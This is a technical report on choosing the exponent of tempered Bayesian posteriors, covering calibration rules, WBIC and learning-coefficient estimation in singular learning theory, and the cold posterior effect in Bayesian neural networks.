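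Changing the loss moved the posterior to the right place, and calibrating the scale gave it a suitable width. The calibrated scale fell from 0.41 to 0.23 as the sample grew from 100 to 400 patients, so a constant scale would not have worked. The sandwich derivation assumes a smooth loss, but misclassification loss jumps between 0 and 1.

A Gibbs posterior can also use a model with a loss other than log loss. Jewson and colleagues keep the model but replace the KL divergence with a divergence less sensitive to the tails, such as the Hellinger distance. When the model is wrong, this changes which member of the model family counts as best, which an exponent on the likelihood cannot do.

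### Exponents that shrink as the sample grows

Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior assumes a different kind of error, in which the model generated an ideal data set and we observe a corrupted version of it. It conditions only on the two data sets being within some distance R of each other, whereas the standard posterior conditions on the two being identical.

Suppose the distance is a KL divergence and R has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The probability that R exceeds a distance d is then e^(−αd). In a large sample, the distance between the observed data and member θ is roughly θ's average log loss minus a constant, so this probability is proportional to the likelihood raised to the power α/n. Miller and Dunson's exponent for general n is

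$$\eta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}$$

The exponent α/(α + n) is close to 1 when n is much smaller than α and close to α/n when n is much larger. The effective sample size, nα/(α + n), never exceeds α, so the posterior stops narrowing as more observations arrive.

The running example shows why someone might want this. The truth is 0.81 nats from the KL-optimal distribution. Setting the mean of R to 0.81 gives α = 1.24 and, at n = 100, η = 0.012. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.9, although the sample mean is accurate to about 0.2. Corruption of 0.81 nats inflated the variance here, but it could just as well have moved the mean by 1.27. An analyst who knows only the size of the corruption cannot rule that out, and more data of the same kind would not help. More data would help if the goal were to estimate the mean of the population actually sampled, and the coarsened posterior is much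 too wide for that purpose.

Choosing η by forecast quality can also produce exponents of order 1/n. Ray and colleagues simulated a regression whose model omitted one of three predictors and assumed a noise variance of 1. The omitted predictor raised the true residual variance to 2, so an exponent of 1/2 would have given correct coverage. They selected η by leave-one-out cross-validation, scoring the log loss of the mixture forecast. The selected exponent fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, whereas the exponent SafeBayes selected on the same data settled near a constant.

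The running example suggests an explanation. The forecast variance is 1 + 1/(nη), and the expected squared error of the forecast is 4 + 4/n. The expected log loss is lowest when the two are equal, which requires η of about 1/(3n), or 0.0033 at n = 100. The posterior must then be wide enough to supply the variance that the model lacks. This rule therefore favors hypercompression, because the η it selects makes the mixture forecast nearly perfect but leaves the mean with a posterior standard deviation of 1.7.

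Ray and colleagues did not see this behaviour in real data when they repeated the exercise on subsamples from a survey of 28,155 men's wages. The cross-validation rule always selected an effectively infinite exponent, which puts all the weight on the maximum likelihood estimate. SafeBayes, whose exponent they capped at 1, mostly selected values close to 1.

Ray and colleagues also prove how fast the exponent η can shrink as the sample size n grows before the usual large-sample results fail. The posterior becomes approximately normal around the maximum likelihood estimate only if nη grows without limit. For the posterior mean to be as good as that estimate, √n·η must also grow without limit, because the prior shifts the mean by about 1/(nη) and the sampling error is about 1/√n. If nη converges to a constant, the posterior can keep the prior's form however large n gets.

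### A check that cannot distinguish exponents

Zafar and Nicholls proposed in 2024 to choose the smallest exponent η that passes a posterior predictive check. For each η, they draw parameters from the power posterior and simulate data from the model at each draw. The exponent fails if the real data nearly always have a lower log likelihood than the simulated data. They reported promising results for a model of how word meanings change over time.

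In the running example, the check gives the same result for every exponent η. It evaluates the real data at the posterior mean, which does not depend on η when the prior is flat. The log likelihood of the simulated data depends only on the noise around the drawn parameter, and the untempered model fixes the variance of that noise at 1. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate* proves that the result then cannot depend on η. Here the squared residuals add up to about 396, where the model predicts about 100, so the check rejects every exponent. If the model had assumed too large a variance, the check would have accepted every exponent, and the rule would have returned the smallest one on the list.

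For a normal regression with unknown variance and a standard reference prior, the result depends on η, the sample size and the number of coefficients, but not on the data, so an analyst could work out the selected exponent before collecting any. Informative priors and other likelihoods remove this exact degeneracy, so the theorem does not contradict the results on word meanings.

### Different aims in the same example

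The rules give very different exponents for one simple problem. The values below are this report's own calculations for the running example, with a very wide normal prior:

| Aim | Rule | η at n = 100 | η at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low log loss for a single draw from the posterior | Random-draw SafeBayes, capped at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| As much learning as under a correct model | Holmes and Walker | about 1 | about 1 |
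| Intervals with correct coverage | Syring and Martin; Lyddon and co-authors | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Allowance for corruption of about 0.81 nats | Coarsened posterior with α = 1.24 | 0.012 | 0.00012 |
| Low log loss for the mixture forecast | Cross-validation | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

SafeBayes and cross-validation both use log loss on new observations, but their results are at opposite ends of the table. SafeBayes scores each posterior draw separately, so posterior spread only increases its loss. Lowering η from 1 to 0.25 adds about 7.8 nats over 100 observations, and SafeBayes would select a larger value if η were not capped at 1. Cross-validation averages the draws' predictions before scoring them, so the spread makes up for the variance missing from the model.

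More data would not make these answers agree, because they answer different questions. An analyst who reports "η = 0.25" therefore needs to say what the value is for.

Choosing η from the data also breaks the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues started from. Suppose a rule selects 0.5 from the first 50 observations and 0.25 from all 100. An analyst who updates the first posterior with the new observations weights the first 50 by 0.5 and the rest by 0.25, while one who starts again weights all 100 by 0.25, so their posteriors differ. Onizuka points out that the exponent in Syring and Martin's algorithm also depends on the chosen level, so a 90% interval and a 95% interval may come from different posteriors. An analyst who fixes the scale by judgement before seeing the data avoids both problems but has no assurance about coverage.

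## The inverse temperature in learning-coefficient estimation

Statisticians choose the exponent η to control how strongly the data affect the posterior. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, uses the same exponent, written β, to estimate the free energy of the ordinary posterior and the learning coefficient λ, which describes how quickly good parameters become scarce as we demand a lower loss. Here β only determines which distribution we sample to make the estimates.

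### Singular models and the volume of good parameters

Watanabe calls a model regular if a single parameter minimizes the expected log loss and the loss curves upwards in every direction from it. Any other model is singular, such as a network with weights a and b that outputs abx for input x. The weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same function, so the best parameters form a curve instead of a point. Mixture models and hidden Markov models are also singular, and Watanabe remarks that a model designed to extract hidden structure is naturally singular.

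For a regular model with d parameters, the free energy is approximately the total log loss of the best fit plus (d/2) log n. This sum is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In a singular model, the (d/2) log n penalty is generally too large because some combinations of parameters barely affect the predictions.

The learning coefficient replaces d/2. Write K(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ₀) for the excess loss and V(ε) for the prior probability of the parameters with K(θ) < ε. As ε goes to zero,

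$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. Consider a model with one weight w and a flat prior near zero:

- If the excess loss is w², it is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2). The interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the excess loss is w⁴, it is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/4). The interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

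Reducing the tolerance ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 10 and the second by only 3.2. A smaller λ therefore means that more parameters remain acceptable at a strict tolerance. Furman and Lau (2024) explain in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that specifying an acceptable parameter takes about λ more bits each time an already small tolerance is halved. In the two-weight network, if the true function is zero, the excess loss is proportional to a²b², so m is 2 and λ is 1/2, whereas half the parameter count is 1.

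The connection to the free energy takes one integral. Suppose m = 1 and ignore the random variation of the data around their expected loss. The marginal likelihood, divided by the likelihood of the best parameter, is then

$$\int e^{-nK(\theta)}\pi(\theta)\,d\theta \;\approx\; c\lambda\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\varepsilon \;=\; c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}$$

Its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. Watanabe's full result allows for the random variation and for larger m:

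$$F = nL_n(\theta_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

Here Lₙ is the average log loss on the data, and O_p(1) is a random term that stays bounded as n grows. Calculating λ from this theory requires knowing the true distribution, and the algebraic geometry is difficult even then, so in practice researchers estimate λ by sampling.

### From an integral over temperatures to a single temperature

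The free energy is hard to calculate directly, because the prior puts most of its probability on parameters with almost no likelihood. Physicists have long solved the equivalent problem by thermodynamic integration, which Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, trace to Kirkwood's work in 1935. Friel and Pettitt brought a version into statistics in 2008 under the name "power posteriors". Define

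$$F(\beta) = -\log\int \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i\mid\theta)^\beta\,d\theta$$

At β = 0 the integrand is the prior, so F(0) = 0. At β = 1, F is the free energy. Differentiating with respect to β gives the average total loss under the power posterior, and therefore

$$F(1) = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[nL_n(\theta)\big]\,d\beta$$

where the expectation is over parameters sampled at exponent β. Friel and Pettitt sampled at a ladder of exponents from 0 to 1, averaged the log likelihood at each, and approximated the integral from those averages. The posteriors between 0 and 1 are stepping stones from the prior to the ordinary posterior, and nobody has to believe any of them.

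Raising β shifts weight towards parameters with lower losses, so the average loss falls steadily as β rises. By the mean value theorem, exactly one exponent β* therefore has an average loss equal to the whole integral, as Watanabe proves. If we knew β*, one sampling run there would be enough to estimate the integral. Friel and colleagues show that the power posterior at β* has the same KL divergence to the prior as to the ordinary posterior, but finding β* directly from this property is usually no easier than calculating the free energy.

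### Where 1/log n comes from

Watanabe's solution is to approximate β* for large samples. Near the optimum, the prior probability of an excess loss around K is proportional to K^(λ−1), and the power posterior multiplies it by e^(−nβK). The result is a gamma distribution with shape λ and rate nβ, whose mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by n gives the average excess in total loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[nK(\theta)] \approx \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

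The free energy exceeds the total loss at θ₀ by about λ log n. The two agree when λ/β = λ log n, or

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

The unknown λ has cancelled, so using this exponent requires no knowledge of the true distribution. Watanabe calls the average total loss at this exponent the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC. In regular models it agrees with BIC in large samples.

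The derivation holds only to leading order. Random variation in the data shifts β* by a relative amount of order 1/√(log n), which shrinks very slowly as n grows. This term vanishes in regular models. The proof also requires relatively finite variance, a condition that holds if the model is correct or regular but can fail if it is neither.

The exponent β depends only on n and is the same whether the model is correct or misspecified, provided the theorem's conditions hold. It is used to estimate the free energy at β = 1, where the data have full weight. At n = 10,000, β is 0.11, but using this value doesn't imply that the analyst distrusts the model or thinks the data deserve 11% of their usual weight.

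Suppose the prior in the running example is centred on the sample mean and has variance v. The average excess in total loss over the sample mean is n/[2(nβ + 1/v)], and its integral from β = 0 to 1 is ½ log(1 + nv). With n = 100 and v = 1, the integral is 2.31 nats and WBIC gives 2.20. An exponent of 0.21 would reproduce the free energy exactly, while 1/log n is 0.22. Neither calculation uses the true variance of 4, which gave η = 1/4 for a calibrated interval.

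### The bias of WBIC

The approximation is worse with a wide prior. At v = 100, the free energy is 4.6 nats above the total loss at the sample mean, but WBIC is only 2.3 nats above it. The exact exponent is 0.11, half of 1/log n, because the free energy includes a penalty for the prior's width that WBIC omits. This penalty doesn't grow with n, so the theorem still holds, but it can matter at realistic sample sizes.

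Friel and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. WBIC was generally adequate with informative priors, but with wide priors and small samples it tended to overestimate the log marginal likelihood, and so to underestimate the free energy, which is its negative. In a normal model with 50 observations, the error grew as the prior variance increased from 10 to 1,000.

Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identifies one source of bias. On average, WBIC equals the total loss at θ₀ plus λ log n, minus a constant ν called the singular fluctuation. It measures how much the log likelihoods of individual observations vary across posterior samples:

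$$\nu = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}_\beta\big(\log p(x_i\mid\theta)\big)\Big]$$

We can estimate ν from the samples already drawn for WBIC, which makes the correction cheap. Imai tested it on regressions of the strength of 42 pine specimens, where the exact answer is available, and on simulated data to which he fitted a mixture of two normal distributions. The log marginal likelihoods were:

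| | Reference value | WBIC | WBIC corrected for ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, first regression | −310.13 | −308.09 | −310.10 |
| Pine, second regression | −301.70 | −299.33 | −300.83 |
| Normal mixture, n = 50 | −74.32 | −73.36 | −73.90 |
| Normal mixture, n = 200 | −288.84 | −287.81 | −288.40 |

The correction reduced the error in all four cases, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in general. Imai removes the bias relative to the two leading terms of the expansion, but the free energy also has constant terms. In a regular model, the fitted loss is on average ν below the loss at θ₀, which lowers both the free energy and WBIC. In the running example, ν is 2. With a prior variance of 100, the correction reduces WBIC's error from 2.3 nats to about 0.3. With a prior variance of 1, WBIC is only 0.1 nats too low before the correction and about 1.9 nats too high after it.

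### Estimating λ around one trained network

For a neural network, researchers usually want λ itself, and only around the solution that training found. Lau and colleagues proposed a local estimator in 2023, which Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, write as

$$\hat\lambda(\theta^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\beta,\gamma}\big[L_n(\theta)\big] - L_n(\theta^*)\Big)$$

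where θ* is the trained solution. This rearranges the relation between average excess loss and λ/β. (Furman and Lau print 1/β in place of the leading β, but Watanabe's theorem requires β.)

The samples come from a power posterior with a Gaussian tether, which keeps them close to θ*:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\Big\}$$

Without a penalty for moving away from θ*, a sampler could drift to distant solutions with a different λ. The penalty is mathematically a normal prior centred on θ*, but it doesn't represent a belief about where the best parameter lies.

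The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts at θ* and repeats one update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{s}{2}\Big[-n\beta\nabla L_B(\theta_t) + \gamma(\theta^*-\theta_t)\Big] + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t\sim N(0,\,sI)$$

Here, s is the step size and L_B is the average loss on a small random batch of data. The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards lower loss, the second pulls them back towards θ*, and ξ adds random noise. The estimator averages the loss over the visited weights, subtracts the loss at θ*, and multiplies by nβ.

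Small batches make the method practical for large networks, but they remove the formal guarantee that the samples follow the intended distribution. Furman and Lau therefore tested the sampler empirically. On a small network with two hidden layers, its estimates agreed with those of a standard sampler that uses all the data at each step, for data sets of 100 to 100,000 observations. They also tested it on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices, because Aoyagi had derived the exact learning coefficients of these networks. The estimates were close to those values in networks of up to 100 million parameters.

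These are good tests of the sampler, but each network could represent the function that generated the data. The theoretical values were also for the global learning coefficient, the smallest of the local ones, but Furman and Lau measured the local coefficient at a randomly generated optimum. They expected the two to be close.

The estimate also depends on which loss we subtract. In the running example at n = 100 and β = 1/log n, subtracting the loss at the sample mean gives almost exactly λ = 1/2 if the tether is weak. Subtracting the loss at the true mean μ instead gives an average of λ − βν, which is only 0.07 here. The difference shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n as n grows. For singular models, Watanabe warns against substituting the fitted minimum for θ₀, because overfitting can put the fitted loss much further below the loss at θ₀.

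### Why practitioners use other temperatures

Lau and colleagues used β = 1/log n. According to Chen and Murfet, later researchers chose other values because the sampler behaved better. Watanabe's theorem allows this because its formula for the average excess loss holds for β = β₀/log n with any positive constant β₀. Estimating the free energy from a single run requires β₀ = 1, but estimating λ does not, because the estimator multiplies the average excess loss by whichever β was used.

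The theorem covers sequences in which nβ grows without limit. With a real network, researchers choose one value of nβ, and they cannot tell from a single value whether n is large enough. In recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and Murfet used nβ = 10, γ = 300 and 100 steps. An effective sample size of 10 would be far too small for learning about the parameters of such a model, but as a sampler setting it only means that the weights explore regions where the loss is noticeably higher than at the solution.

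At these settings the tether also affects the estimate. If the loss near θ* rises as ½hw² in one direction, a fully converged sampler adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate, instead of 1/2. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a direction with curvature h = 1 adds 0.016, and even h = 30 adds only 0.25. The estimate therefore counts a direction in proportion to how strongly the loss constrains it relative to the tether. Convergence is a further concern. For one of Chen and Murfet's two step sizes, 10⁻⁵, the variance in a nearly flat direction has reached only about a quarter of its final value after 100 steps.

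### How the estimate changes with β

The estimate can depend on β even with a perfect sampler, no tether and unlimited data. Suppose that the excess loss of a single weight is

$$K(w) = 0.01w^2 + w^4$$

Very close to zero the quadratic term is larger, so λ is 1/2. But the quartic term takes over once |w| exceeds 0.1, and at a small β most of the samples lie there. The table gives the local estimate, the sample size at which β = 1/log n produces each value of nβ, and an alternative estimate based on the variance of the loss, β² Var(nLₙ):

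| nβ | Sample size n if β = 1/log n | Estimate from average loss | Estimate from variance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 650 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | about 117,000 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | about 17 million | 0.49 | 0.49 |

At nβ = 100, the estimate is close to 1/4, the value for a purely quartic loss. It correctly describes the loss at the scale the samples cover, but it is well below the learning coefficient, which is the limit as that scale shrinks to zero. A researcher with 650 observations who followed Watanabe's choice exactly would still report 0.27. The theorem guarantees the limit, but the weak quadratic term noticeably affects the estimate only with far more data.

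Chen and Murfet describe β as controlling the resolution of the measurement. They break down the distribution of text into patterns of different strengths, which they call modes. Common word pairs, for example, produce stronger modes than rare ones. They prove that removing the weak modes from the data changes the estimate by at most an amount that rises with β. At low β, the estimate should therefore reflect only the network's coarser structure.

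The conditions for this theorem are demanding. The network's gradients and log probabilities must depend very little on the weak modes, and the tether must outweigh the curvature of the loss. At the Pythia settings, the second condition requires the gradient to change by less than 30 per unit of distance. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of this for large transformers, and the nearest figure they cite is a maximum curvature of 150 in a small image network. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would bring the requirement closer to that figure. The one-weight example needs none of these conditions, so the general idea that the inverse temperature controls resolution is better supported than its application to language patterns.

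### Estimators that use several temperatures

If the average loss were exactly linear in 1/β, its slope would be λ. Watanabe's two-temperature estimator uses this directly:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\beta_1}[nL_n(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{\beta_2}[nL_n(\theta)]}{1/\beta_1 - 1/\beta_2}$$

It doesn't require the loss at θ₀ or θ*, so there is no need to choose which one to subtract. Wei and colleagues extended the idea in 2022 by fitting a straight line through the average losses at several temperatures. The variance estimate in the table is the slope at a single temperature. Physicists call the corresponding quantity the heat capacity.

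Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, point out that the relation need not be linear at finite n, especially in deep networks, so the slope depends on the temperatures we choose. They fit a quadratic curve and take its slope at β = 1/log n. In their experiments they sampled at 12 values of β, from 0.1/log n to 10/log n, and fitted the curve to those within a factor of four of 1/log n. They also report the difference between the linear and quadratic fits as a measure of the error from assuming a constant slope.

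One of their tests used a simulated regression with 2,000 observations, built from the internal features of a frozen network. The parameter was a low-rank matrix whose true rank matched the rank the model allowed. The quadratic fit and the simpler estimators all agreed with a prediction based on local curvature, which is not surprising when curvature determines the answer. In general, the quadratic fit reduces the dependence on the chosen range of temperatures, but it still estimates the slope at 1/log n. With 650 observations in the one-weight example, it would give about 0.26 rather than 1/2.

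Estimates at several temperatures are more informative than a single one. If the estimate is stable over a wide range of the inverse temperature β, this suggests that the loss has the same shape across the corresponding scales. If the estimate keeps changing, each value describes the loss at its own scale, and none can safely be called the learning coefficient.

### What λ and ν imply for predictions

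The learning coefficient also determines how well a posterior predicts, together with the singular fluctuation ν. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, derives the expected log loss on a new observation at a fixed β. For a parameter drawn at random from the power posterior it is approximately

$$L(\theta_0) + \frac1n\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\beta} + \nu\Big)$$

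and for the forecast that averages the model's densities over the posterior it is

$$L(\theta_0) + \frac1n\Big(\frac{\lambda-\nu}{\beta} + \nu\Big)$$

Sampling away from the optimum adds λ/(nβ) to the loss, and averaging the sampled predictions subtracts ν/(nβ). Both amounts grow as the posterior gets hotter. If ν does not change with β, a hotter posterior therefore improves the averaged forecast when ν exceeds λ and worsens it when ν is smaller.

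At β = 1, ν cancels from the excess loss of the averaged forecast, leaving λ/n. This holds even for misspecified models that satisfy Watanabe's conditions. Summing λ/i over the first n observations gives about λ log n, the leading penalty in the free energy.

In a regular model, λ = d/2 and ν = tr(GJ⁻¹)/2, with the same J and G as in the sandwich covariance. If the model is also correct, G equals J, so ν = λ and β disappears:

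$$L(\theta_0) + \frac1n\Big(\frac{\lambda-\lambda}{\beta}+\lambda\Big) = L(\theta_0)+\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

To first order in 1/n, tempering then neither helps nor harms the averaged forecast, and any difference has to come from smaller terms.

The running example is regular but misspecified. With J = 1 and G = 4, λ is 1/2 and ν is 2, so the excess loss of the averaged forecast is (2 − 1.5/β)/n. At n = 100 this is 0.005 nats for β = 1 and −0.04 for β = 1/4. The exact values are 0.005 and −0.038, which differ by the 0.043 nats found earlier for the same change in the exponent. The negative value means the averaged forecast predicts better than the KL-optimal distribution, as in hypercompression.

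A single draw from the posterior does not benefit in this way. Its excess loss is (0.5/β + 2)/n, which rises from 0.025 to 0.04 nats when β falls from 1 to 1/4. The two laws explain why SafeBayes and cross-validation make opposite choices in this example, but they can't identify the best exponent for the mixture. The mixture's predicted loss falls without limit as β falls, but the formula assumes a fixed β and a posterior that concentrates.

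Watanabe also shows how to estimate the loss on new data from the training data alone. At any fixed β, the averaged forecast's loss is higher on new observations than on the training data by about 2ν/n, and ν can be estimated from posterior samples. Adding the estimated gap to the training loss gives the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which is equivalent to Akaike's criterion in large samples when the model is regular and correct.

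In regular models, λ and ν also provide a link to the calibrated learning rates. Their ratio is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\nu} = \frac{d}{\mathrm{tr}(GJ^{-1})}$$

which is the second version of Onizuka's rule for η and equals the familiar 1/4 in the running example. A researcher who measures both λ and ν at some convenient β has therefore also measured how much the ordinary posterior's width is off, whereas the choice β = 1/log n contains no such information. This link does not extend to singular models such as neural networks. There ν can also vary with β, and a value measured at one temperature need not apply at another.

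## Whether neural networks predict better with a flatter or a sharper posterior

Nobody knows how ν changes with temperature in a neural network, so researchers have had to find by experiment which exponent gives the best forecasts. Theorists of misspecification usually recommend an exponent η below 1, yet Bayesian neural networks have often predicted best with an exponent far above 1. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect, since a large exponent corresponds to a low temperature in physics. They later traced most of the effect on the best-studied image data set to data augmentation, but smaller effects sometimes remain without it.

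### The original experiments

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many networks whose weights are drawn from the posterior. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested two Bayesian neural networks. The first was ResNet-20, an image classifier, trained on the 50,000 small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set, which fall into ten classes. The second was a CNN-LSTM, a text classifier, trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. Each weight had a normal prior with variance 1.

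They raised both the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. At T = 0.1, for example, the likelihood's exponent η is 10 and the prior variance falls from 1 to 0.1.

At T = 1, the averaged forecast classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy and log loss both improved markedly below T = 0.1, and the average still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. On the film reviews, accuracy was about 82% at T = 1, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

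Many earlier papers had used cold posteriors, in at least one case because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues were the first to examine the possible causes systematically. If the model and prior are right, no exponent other than 1 can give a lower log loss on average, so the advantage of cold posteriors had to come from a problem with the sampling, the prior or the likelihood. As a control, they generated artificial data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, and the ordinary posterior (T = 1) predicted best on these data.

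### Better sampling removed the effect on text

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses all the data at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. Running it on CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

On the film reviews, they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss, and it also beat ordinary training. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code with its default settings, accuracy at T = 1 was 85.5%, well above the published figure. The original sampler had missed its accuracy checks by slightly more on text than on images. The effect on text therefore probably came from a sampling problem.

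Approximations that need less computation can create similar problems. A common one replaces the posterior with independent normal distributions, one for each weight. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) states the resulting error in its title. A colder temperature could improve forecasts by correcting this error, even if the exact posterior needed no tempering.

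### Data augmentation

For the image experiments, Wenzel and colleagues had trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each photograph. Izmailov and colleagues switched this augmentation off in the original code, and the effect reversed. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, later compared the same conditions with settings tuned for accurate sampling. The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. (Batch and filter response normalization are two ways of rescaling a network's internal signals.)

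| Experiment | Augmentation | η = 1 | Larger η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues, batch normalization | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% (η = 10) |
| Izmailov and colleagues, filter response normalization | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% (η = 10) |
| Ng and colleagues | yes | 88.4% | 92.8% (η chosen from data) |
| Izmailov and colleagues, batch normalization | no | 86.9% | 85.2% (η = 10) |
| Izmailov and colleagues, filter response normalization | no | 84.3% | 80.8% (η = 10) |
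| Wenzel and colleagues, filter response normalization | no | 87.1% | 87.8% (η = 52) |
| Ng and colleagues | no | 89.1% | 89.9% (η chosen from data) |

With data augmentation, a sharper posterior gained about four percentage points in every comparison. Without augmentation, the change ranged from a 3.5-point drop to a 0.8-point gain, and the log loss did not improve in Wenzel and colleagues' version.

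The way the sampler counts augmented images suggests a reason. It sees a new random copy at each step but scales the gradient as if there were only 50,000 observations. If each photograph has K equally likely copies, its contribution to the likelihood is

$$\prod_{k=1}^K p(y\mid x_k,\theta)^{1/K}$$

where x₁, …, x_K are the copies and y is their shared label. Each copy therefore counts as 1/K of an observation, and an exponent of η = K would count it as a whole one.

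With data augmentation, the right number of observations to count is not obvious, because copies of one photograph are not independent evidence. Izmailov and colleagues consider a lower temperature reasonable because augmentation gives the model more data. Wenzel and colleagues' analysis implies that the number of observations should stay at 50,000.

The number of copies cannot fully explain the effect. According to Ng and colleagues, Kapoor and co-authors found in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that adjusting for this number did not completely remove the effect. Nabarro and co-authors, also in 2022, still found the effect after accounting for the dependence between copies.

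### Curated labels

Aitchison argues in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that sharper posteriors predict better because the labels in benchmark data sets are more reliable than the likelihood implies. Suppose that three annotators label an image independently, each choosing a class with the probabilities the network assigns, and that the image enters the data set only if they agree. The probability that all three choose class y is p(y | x, θ)³, so each image in the data set contributes its likelihood raised to the power η = 3.

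This gives an exponent above 1 an exact meaning. If a network assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two classes, their cubes are 0.512 and 0.008. The remaining 0.48 is the probability that the annotators disagree and the image is left out.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 limit how much of the cold posterior effect label curation can explain. Turning off data augmentation removed or greatly reduced the effect, even though the labels were unchanged. The exponents are also very large. Taken literally, the best one in Wenzel and colleagues' test without augmentation would require 52 unanimous annotators per image. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* produced a cold posterior effect by curating labels artificially, but did not find one in a real curated data set.

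A sharper posterior can also help where there are no human labels. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian networks that learned to play simplified Atari games by trial and error. Across 50 runs at each of five temperatures, scores were higher at lower temperatures. Curation can't be the cause of this result. But the networks' actions affect the data they learn from, so the result may not carry over to ordinary prediction.

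### Unsuitable priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. When they drew random networks from the prior, a typical draw assigned almost every CIFAR-10 image to the same few classes. The effect also grew stronger as they made a network deeper or wider. But the best temperature stayed well below 1 for every prior variance they tried, so cold posteriors are unlikely to help only by narrowing the prior.

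Ng and colleagues report that, in a large study by Fortuin and co-authors, η = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss under priors with heavier tails. However, these untempered posteriors tended to predict worse than tempered ones with normal priors. A change of prior that removes the cold posterior effect therefore does not necessarily improve predictions.

Izmailov and colleagues found much less sensitivity to the choice of prior. On the film reviews, three families of priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% at T = 1. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both priors and sampling methods. It cites work from 2022 arguing that the effect depends on the architecture and that data augmentation does not remove it for all models.

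### Underfitting

Zhang and co-authors argued in 2024 that the cold posterior effect indicates underfitting, meaning that the posterior at η = 1 fits the training data less closely than it should. Ng and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhang and co-authors that, when only the likelihood is tempered, η = 1 can be optimal only if new data would leave the training loss unchanged.

The connection comes from differentiating the forecast's expected log loss with respect to η. Write p̄_η for the averaged forecast, π_η for the power posterior and π_η⁺ for the same posterior after a Bayesian update on one new observation x. Then

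$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log \bar p_\eta(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta^{+}}[nL_n(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[nL_n(\theta)]\Big]$$

where nLₙ(θ) is the total training loss. If one more observation would on average improve the posterior's fit to the data it already has, then raising η improves the forecast.

For the running example with a flat prior, let the true variance be s². At η = 1 the derivative is

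$$\frac{s^2-1}{2(n+1)}$$

An exponent of 1 gives the best forecast when the model's assumed variance of 1 is correct. A smaller exponent improves the forecast when the true variance is 4, and a larger one improves it when the true variance is 1/4. With a variance of 1/4, the observations cluster more tightly than the model expects, so each carries more information about the mean than the model assumes. An exponent of 4 would then give the 95% interval for the mean correct coverage, but with 100 observations it would reduce the log loss of the forecast by only 0.003 nats.

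Izmailov and colleagues observed underfitting in this sense. They describe networks drawn from the posterior at T = 1 as having suboptimal training loss. Averaging many of these networks made up for their individual weaknesses on clean test images, but not on noisy ones. On handwritten digits with strong noise added, one such network classified about 20% correctly, while an ordinarily trained network classified nearly 60% correctly. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 eliminated this difference.

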